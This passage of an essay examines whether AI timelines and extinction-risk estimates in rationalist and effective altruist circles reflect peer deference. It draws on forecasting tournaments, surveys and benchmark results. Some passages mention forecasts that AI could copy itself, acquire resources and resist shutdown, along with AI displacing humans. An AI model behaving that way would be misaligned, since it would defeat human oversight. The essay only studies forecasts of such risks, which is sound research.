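The authors hadn't explained why they chose 10% or allowed for any uncertainty about it. One of their supporting arguments was also backwards. They expected faster growth partly because companies now release models sooner after training. But if GPT-4 came out seven months after its initial training and a recent model came out one month after, the two models finished training six months further apart than their release dates suggest, so progress has been slower than it looks.

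Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it and agreed to remove this argument. His updated model allows for uncertainty about the 10% and gives slightly later dates. He still disagreed with titotal about method, and titotal thought most of the objections also applied to the new version. A blogger who defended the model pointed out that it was never meant to start from nanoseconds, since AI that can only work for nanoseconds can't speed up research. He also thought an AI able to work reliably for a year would need little extra skill to work for two, and that people who have to make decisions need a best guess.

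The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 10%. The ten doublings would take 36 months with 5% and 24 months with 15%, so the choice matters less for this threshold than the nanosecond test suggests. Still, a reader who accepted the date because it came with simulations was relying partly on a barely explained assumption.

The critique received one of the higher scores on LessWrong at the time and was similarly well received on the EA Forum. A community that simply punished dissent would not have rewarded an attack on its best-known scenario. But a million people had already visited the scenario's website, and the critique probably reached only a fraction of them.

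### What members think their colleagues believe

People can also defer to a group whose opinion they have misjudged. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), about 125 alignment researchers and 250 active effective altruists rated their agreement with statements, then predicted how their community would answer. AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, recruited respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and gave $40 to charity for each eligible one.

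The alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues were more pessimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than those colleagues said they were. They were accurate about the field's views on more technical questions, such as which research directions are most promising.

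Mistakes of this kind could spread both beliefs without anyone making an argument. Suppose a researcher's independent impression is 2040 and her colleagues' average is 2036, but she thinks it is 2030. If she gives their view half the weight, she moves to 2035 instead of 2038 and ends up with a shorter timeline than the people she meant to agree with. A newcomer who wants to fit in would make the same mistake. If she then announces her new date, she gives others a reason to think the community expects AI sooner than it does.

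Rob Bensinger made a similar mistake in 2021, when he overestimated how worried other safety researchers were. People may get these impressions from whoever speaks most, since someone who expects AGI in three years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in fifteen. In written comments to AE Studio, some of the researchers complained that the field was insular and overly influenced by a few thought leaders. AE Studio used a language model to summarise the comments, so its summary doesn't show how many people made these complaints.

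The respondents may have judged the wider community better than AE Studio thought. The active effective altruists predicted that their community would rate AI risk 4.43 out of 5 on average as a promising cause, but their own ratings averaged 3.84. A researcher who works on larger surveys of the movement replied that its most engaged members do put AI risk at or near the top. Those surveys asked about priorities rather than promise, but AE Studio acknowledged that its respondents' predictions were closer to the results of an earlier round than their own ratings were. AE Studio's sample may have included too few of the people who care most about AI. If its alignment survey also missed many of the researchers with the shortest timelines, the researchers who did respond may have been right about what their colleagues expected.

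## Debates between worried and sceptical forecasters

If people's estimates rest mainly on what their friends believe, a long debate with capable people who disagree should shift them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, has organised two such debates about AI, one in a large tournament in 2022 and the other in a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. Both times, the worried and sceptical forecasters finished almost as far apart as they started.

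### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, counts 169 forecasters, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, partly in teams, and answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, explains that people in policy debates assume such risks are big enough to matter, but hardly anyone states the probability they start from. Karger wanted to compare the experts' forecasts with those of people who had a record of accuracy.

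Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to do that. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the usual format suits the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-range proxies are hard to find. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, which gave participants an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate (Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

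The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the report on the follow-up project, gives these figures. The tournament's journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion.

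The two groups disagreed much less about the near future than about extinction risk, where their estimates differed eightfold. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander noticed the same pattern across the whole tournament. The groups reached similar answers when they had clear past data to use, as with global warming, but disagreed about things that have never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

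The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every other extinction threat, including nuclear weapons and biological risks, although the gap was much larger for AI. Reading about misaligned AI would not by itself give someone a reason to be more afraid of nuclear war. A general readiness to believe in disasters could explain the pattern. So could choice of career, since people who think a pandemic might end civilisation are more likely to study pandemics. Effective altruism could also explain it, because many people in the movement study existential risk in general, not just AI. The medians can't separate these explanations or show whether the individuals who feared AI most also feared pandemics most.

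### Who the experts were

Some of the participants probably came from the communities often blamed for this disagreement. In a notice on the EA Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked interested readers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Those counted as experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalist existential risk researchers at think tanks. The generalists are especially likely to know effective altruists or be effective altruists themselves.

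But experts and superforecasters did not divide neatly into community members and outsiders. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, later wrote on LessWrong that he had spent so much time on the site that he had mostly forgotten that there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype. As a result, he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them. This is one man's account, but it describes how a member of a like-minded group can hold a belief for good reasons and lose the habit of defending it.

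McCluskey also thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met in the tournament, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw his team's comments and messages dwindle as the tournament went on. If these critics are right, the two sides hardly argued, so their failure to converge is weak evidence of how firmly either side held its view.

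Karger and colleagues offer a different explanation. They write that the stalemate would be less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, rather than weighing clues about the distant future as ideal reasoners would. Confirming existing views is easier when people will never be confronted with the right answer. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. These people also overestimated how high other participants' long-run estimates of AI risk would be.

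The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence for this explanation. In the usual argument for AI risk, the danger arrives once AI becomes more capable than people, so anyone who accepts it should expect little unusual to happen in the next year or two but a great deal to happen later. The misjudgement of other people's views is stronger evidence. Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, and Rob Bensinger in 2021, made the same mistake about their colleagues.

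### Eleven against eleven

The institute responded to its critics with a second project in April and May 2023, which it called an adversarial collaboration. People who disagree work together to state each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasons well. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were people whom the organisers expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

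The organisers recruited the concerned group largely through the communities around AI. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, including people from the research organisations Epoch and Rethink Priorities. Several members had strong public records of short-range forecasting, so the two groups did not differ simply in forecasting accuracy.

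For eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics studied the opposing case much more than the concerned group did. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Partly for this reason, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

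All participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which people live comfortably under permanent machine rule, which many people would count in their P(doom).

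| Estimate | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two groups' estimates never overlapped. Even at the end, the least worried member of the concerned group gave a slightly higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. If the median members of each side had trusted the other side as much as their own, they would have met at about 12.5% by averaging 0.1% and 25% directly, or at just under 2% by averaging the log odds, a scale on which going from 0.1% to 1% is about as big a step as going from 1% to 9%. Both groups ended far from either figure.

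The debate caused little of the change in participants' estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that, after the release of GPT-4, governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a public statement by leading figures had made a slowdown look more likely. A fourth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, a fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Another sceptic's estimate rose only because of a typing error in the original forecast.

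### Arguments understood and not accepted

At the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that arguments without real examples deserve little weight. They also doubted that AI systems would want to harm people on a large scale, expected people to solve the control problem, and thought 2100 was too soon for extinction. The concerned group correctly identified most of these arguments. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group was worried about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and careless companies.

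Each group's account of the other's arguments still had gaps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's EA Forum summary pointed out that the sceptics had left out the argument at the top of the concerned group's list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. The concerned group's account has no separate entry for the sceptics' argument about timelines, that 2100 is too early.

The missing argument matters because each side multiplies the probabilities of a different list of steps. If extinction needs five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 3%. If survival needs five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the probability of survival is about 33%, and of disaster 67%. Neither the 50% nor the 80% is obviously unreasonable, but someone who has only ever multiplied one list will find the other side's answer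 absurd.

Most participants were satisfied with their opponents, but three of the eleven concerned participants said they were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues take the good summaries as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, but acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

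Such disagreements often survive collaboration. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had finished adversarial collaborations in various fields. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could test each other's theories with experiments, whereas the AI debaters had only arguments and the news, so the debaters' failure to converge is not strong evidence that people worried about AI are unusually stubborn.

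### Agreement about the date, up to a point

The median sceptic put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But someone who expects such a system in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2090 can both answer 90%, so the groups' similar answers don't rule out very different timelines.

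The organisers then asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. These answers are timelines rather than risk estimates, because a participant could expect displacement without thinking it a bad outcome.

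The sceptics expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work this century, but to take another three or four centuries to gain power. Some explained this gap by arguing that AI would need strong physical abilities before it could do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would continue to require humans. The institute still lists the gap among its open questions.

The sceptics' estimates depend on the time frame. One of them, called James in the report, said that his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The median probabilities were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The project's journal article, *Belief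 updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), also reports that the differences between the groups shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond.

These figures support the arithmetic explanation for the link between short timelines and high estimates of risk by a fixed date, but they are not a clean test of it, because the organisers lengthened the period and widened the outcomes together. Widening the outcomes alone, to an event in which AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100, raised the sceptics' median to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

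A different set of answers points the other way. The organisers asked for each person's risk estimate if the economy were to grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which would probably need transformative AI. The concerned group gave that a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. If slow timelines were what kept the sceptics calm, then imagining fast AI should have alarmed them. It raised their median estimate fivefold, but only to 0.5%, while the concerned group's was 26%. Likewise, if AI were writing and deploying new AI software by 2030, the medians would be 30% and 0.21%. (At least one concerned participant reasoned that a world which had survived a year of such growth must be fairly safe, so the 26% may be low.)

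The sceptics were more optimistic than the concerned group about some AI capabilities. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, and had slightly higher expectations for AI coding. The large differences were over dangerous AI behaviour. The concerned group's median forecast was a 25% chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, while the sceptics' median was 1%.

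Expecting AI soon therefore raises the concerned group's risk estimates but hardly changes the sceptics'. Everyone in the concerned group agreed they would be more worried if AI wrote its own successors or made a leap in robotics. If a forecaster thinks powerful AI has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, each ten-point rise in the probability that it arrives adds four points to their estimate of the risk. If they think the chance is 0.2%, the same rise adds 0.02 points. If the communities around AI pass on the premise that powerful AI is hard to control, they could link short timelines to high risk estimates even in members who form their timelines entirely on their own.

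### Measuring what would change a mind

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes to answer, and four into questions that took about an hour.

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn about the risk from hearing the answer. It depends on how far the answer would move them and on how likely each answer is. A shocking event that nobody expects scores low, because it will probably not happen and its absence will teach them almost nothing. Let u be the person's present risk estimate, c the chance that the event happens, and u₁ and u₀ the estimates they would hold if it did and if it didn't. Their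 uncertainty at any probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest at one half. The value of information is the expected fall in that uncertainty:

H(u) − [c × H(u₁) + (1 − c) × H(u₀)].

A participant with the alias Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. Riley gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates had halved. Riley would lower the risk estimate to 15% if that happened and raise it to about 34% if it didn't. Riley's uncertainty, measured as entropy with natural logarithms, is 0.6109 now and would average 0.5961 once the researchers' answers were known. This reduction of about 0.015 is 2.4% of what Riley would learn from finding out whether the catastrophe would happen.

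This question's 2.4% was the highest median score among the concerned group's questions for 2030, so no single event by then would settle much. Even the question that scored highest for each person was worth a median of about 5% of the oracle's answer in the concerned group and about 10% among the sceptics. Several favourite topics, including American economic growth above 4% a year and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, were worth nothing to the median member of either group.

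The question that would narrow the disagreement most was whether evaluators (ARC Evals, now METR) would find that AI could copy itself and resist shutdown. For the middle pair of opponents, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average. Most of that would come from the concerned participant lowering their estimate slightly if the evaluators found no such ability. If the evaluators did find it, the sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, and the sceptics thought this finding very unlikely.

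### Whose opinion counts

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The table gives median answers. Before any of these events, the sceptics' median was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
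|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| At least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and others agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek resources and self-preservation | 50% | 21% / 21% | 30% | 0.13% / 0.11% |

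The five researchers were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If they changed their minds, the concerned group's median would fall by about three-quarters and the sceptics' would stay the same. If superforecasters changed their minds, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold, but the concerned group's would rise only from 25% to 28%, although the answer had some value for them. The concerned group thus gave a little weight to the other side's authorities, while the median sceptic gave none to the concerned group's.

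The median person in either group would not have changed their view based on the answer to the third question, which drew on scientists from outside the debate, even though it bears on instrumental convergence, which both groups considered important. Poor wording may be part of the reason, since participants also ignored another question on the same subject while treating related ones as informative. Still, someone worried about relying on their own circle might have welcomed this kind of independent check.

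The concerned group's median estimate would rise from 25% to 32% if the five trusted researchers did not halve their own estimates, because anyone who would be reassured by an event must become a little more worried if it doesn't happen. This outcome, which is by far the more likely one, would also widen the disagreement between Riley and a sceptic called Claire, who put the risk at one in a billion. Riley's estimate would rise while Claire's stayed the same, so the gap between them would grow from 30 percentage points to about 34. Christiano's warnings in 2026 suggest that he is not about to halve his estimate.

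The exact figures should be read with caution. Participants gave these answers in about ten minutes each, and the two medians in a cell can come from different people. The organisers asked a ten-minute and a one-hour version of a question about AI causing deaths on an increasing scale. The concerned group's median risk estimate if this happened was 37% in the short version and 17% in the long one, so the deaths made them more worried in the first case and less worried in the second. The result for the researchers' question is more reliable than most, because its high rank for the concerned group held up when the organisers checked how much could be due to chance.

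Rosenberg and colleagues say the influence may be normative (a wish to stay in step with peers), but they think it is more likely informational. On the informational explanation, if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, some surprising evidence must have come to light, even if you can't guess now what it would be. Rosenberg and colleagues leave the task of separating the two explanations to future work.

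The size of the concerned group's shift gives the informational reading some support. If they had copied the researchers, they would have halved their estimate from 25% to about 12%, as Riley more or less did, but their median answer was 6%. They seem to have imagined a world in which something had gone right, such as a breakthrough in alignment, and given their estimate for that world. The sceptics' answer also fits this reading, because if they only wanted to match their peers, they should have moved most of the way to 5% when the median superforecaster did, but they stopped at 1%.

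However, people are bad at recognising their own conformity. Someone who would follow colleagues to avoid standing alone would be unlikely to give that as the reason for a forecast. A better test would have asked participants for their estimates in a world where the researchers had halved theirs and the participants had already studied everything that persuaded the researchers to do so. Any remaining shift would reflect deference rather than new information.

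Under either reading, the eleven concerned participants' estimates aren't eleven separate findings, because they would move partly together if a handful of researchers changed their views. The same is true of the sceptics' estimates. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, so the question that would most change their minds was roughly whether their own colleagues, and perhaps they themselves, would change their minds.

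### Does stubbornness rule out a cascade?

The concerned group's 25% estimate was not the product of a simple information cascade. A little contrary evidence can overturn a cascade, but eight weeks with eleven careful people who put the risk at a fraction of one percent did not overturn the estimate. The group's initial estimates also ranged from 4% to 65%, a much wider spread than people produce when they copy a single number. By the same reasoning, the sceptics were not in a simple cascade either.

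This is evidence against a cascade among the 22 participants, but much weaker evidence against one in the communities they came from. Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended people who could present the case for concern clearly. If a few members of a community have worked through the arguments and many defer to them, recruiting for that ability will select the few. Nobody ran the experiment on the kind of member Sam Clarke worried about in 2022, who mistakes one person's predicted date for the view of many.

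The debate also supplied little new evidence, since participants on both sides mostly exchanged arguments that were already public. The political reaction to GPT-4 that spring was new evidence, and three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates in response. People who held their beliefs only to please their friends would have had less reason to do so.

Counting correlated opinions as if they were independent could keep a group's estimates stable in a debate that would break an information cascade. Suppose a worried participant knows a hundred worried colleagues and meets eleven sceptics. If errors within each camp have a correlation of 0.3, the hundred are worth about 3.3 independent opinions and the eleven about 2.8, so the participant should give the two camps nearly equal weight and move a long way towards the sceptics. A participant who simply counts heads will leave with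 roughly the same estimate and feel that they have weighed everything fairly.

Eight weeks of arguments from superforecasters barely changed the concerned group's estimates, but the peer questions suggest that three alignment researchers changing their minds could cut its median by three-quarters. Such a group will look like independent thinkers in any debate with outsiders, even if its members are strongly influenced by their peers. It may also be behaving sensibly, since alignment researchers see more of the relevant evidence than superforecasters do. Goldman and Barnett would ask whether a change among the researchers reflected that evidence or only one another's views, but the collaboration couldn't answer this.

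The way the organisers selected participants explains some of the stalemate. They chose people who gave answers below 1% or whom they expected to give answers above 10%. This left out anyone near 5%, who might have been the easiest to persuade. The two groups also came from different backgrounds. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that mostly resolve within two years, and in one large project the average question stayed open for 214 days. Over a few months, things usually stay roughly as they are, so the title tends to go to people who assume they will. People who think the world is about to change beyond recognition have a reason to go into AI safety.

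Rosenberg and colleagues similarly found that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, such as large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This difference in outlook could produce both short timelines and high risk estimates without any influence from a community, because someone who trusts long chains of reasoning is more likely to accept both the argument from today's trends to superhuman AI and the argument from superhuman AI to disaster.

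Readers of the institute's summary doubted that this was a difference in outlook. One asked whether the concerned group trusts multi-step arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another suggested that the burden of proof creates the difference, because sceptics only need to point out that extinction by AI has never happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to build a model of why. The experts' higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks in the 2022 tournament are weak evidence of a general outlook, since these were different people and many of them had chosen to study catastrophe.

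One commenter replied sharply to the second reader that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so failing to move a group of smart people with good records, even to a risk of 1 or 2%, is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The commenter also thought the stakes were unequal, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. They granted that the superforecasters might have biases of their own. They also wondered whether LessWrong works like academic philosophy, with a strong culture of taking arguments seriously, except that its members do reach consensus on some big questions. They thought this consensus could make members too optimistic about the power of argument, or could come from similar personalities among the people who like the site.

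The organisers noticed hints of such personality differences. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, which suggests they were more conscientious. Early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. This evidence is only suggestive, because the participants took no personality test and some may have missed deadlines because they had demanding jobs.

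The sceptics said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their estimates, and that theory alone did not persuade them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't match the 2023 question about AI that copies itself and evades shutdown, but it is much closer to such a demonstration than anything the participants had seen at the time. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether the sceptics have changed theirs as much as they said they would. It would also be worth asking the concerned group whether their new estimates come from reading about the attack or from hearing what Christiano and the other four thought of it.

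## How the forecasts of each group have turned out

Debate didn't show which side was right, but some of the shorter-range questions now have answers. If community members share good evidence, their near-term forecasts should be more accurate than outsiders'. There is no reason to expect this from a cascade, in which everyone relies on the few people who started it.

People who always expect rapid change will seem well informed about any field that happens to be changing rapidly, so it also matters how accurate their forecasts were in fields where change was slow.

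### Thirty-eight answers from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers give the probability that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
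| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which would favour the experts' forecasts by about 3 to 1.

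The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They forecast that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against the superforecasters' 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer only on AI. The AI experts may have been closer because they understood their field, or because they shared a common enthusiasm for one's own subject and AI happened to progress quickly.

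The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

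The best reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI (0.38%) to the experts' (3%) was the superforecasters' record of accuracy. That reason is now weaker because they were no more accurate than the experts in these results, but equal accuracy is no reason to prefer the experts' estimate either. The results also provide little direct evidence about the rationalist and effective altruist communities, because the institute grouped people by expertise, not by community membership.

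Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier set of contests. Starting in 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH, MMLU and other benchmarks, and the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while the superforecasters underestimated the scores most. Grey and Segerie, however, write that experts underpredicted progress even more than the forecasters did. Both sources cite Steinhardt, though they may mean different experts, and we can't tell from these contests whether expertise helped.

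### People who expected AI by 2030

A survey for 2025 comes closer to testing the communities themselves. The website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast how AI would progress that year, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

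| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
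| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were right or nearly right about most of the benchmarks, and their forecasts erred in both directions. They also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On six of the seven measures, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did.

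A group that only repeated its leaders' optimism would probably have done worse than these respondents did. But nobody put the same questions to a comparable group of outsiders, so the survey doesn't show that the respondents did better than others would have. Epoch AI compared the respondents with each other and found that those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI didn't publish the same comparison for risk estimates.

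Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't settle when powerful AI will arrive. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. He differs from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project mainly on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Two people who disagree about this could predict next year's scores equally well and still have timelines twenty years apart. Revenue is a better test of doubts like Erdil's, because customers pay for work that is useful to them. Revenue grew almost twice as fast as even this optimistic group expected.

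### Experts who were still too slow

The wider expert panel, LEAP, has continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 its members forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

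A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so the jump in score may overstate the improvement.

The next example depends on more problems. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the best AI completes four times out of five. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that nearly all the progress the experts had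 expected by December had already happened, with more than seven months to go.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the institute reported in February that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. The institute's own trend line in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity in November 2026. By July, according to the institute, several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The trend line was more accurate than the superforecasters' forecast, though matching a score is easier than beating it. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, also disputes how the institute summarised its survey.

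### What METR's staff expected

METR's staff share social circles with many AI lab and safety researchers, and most seem to have short timelines. In an informal poll, Jurkovic, then an intern there, found that more than half of the employees thought AGI was at least 50% likely by the end of 2030. He guessed that the share among all employees was about 80%.

By mid-December 2025, Nikola Jurkovic had also asked colleagues about METR's 50% horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. The longest horizon METR had then measured was 2 hours and 42 minutes. One reader thought the forecast was far above trend. That is true if the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, because it would then reach only about ten hours by the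 end of 2026. If it doubles every four months, it would reach about 26 hours.

Outsiders had expected slower progress. In October, traders on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), a play-money market, had put the chance of a horizon of 16 hours or more at about 22%. Their deadline was four months earlier, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

In early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The staff's first forecast therefore looks right, but it may never be possible to check the second. METR's estimates become unreliable above 16 hours, and in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The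 staff foresaw this problem and gave only about a 60% chance that METR would report a comparable figure by December.

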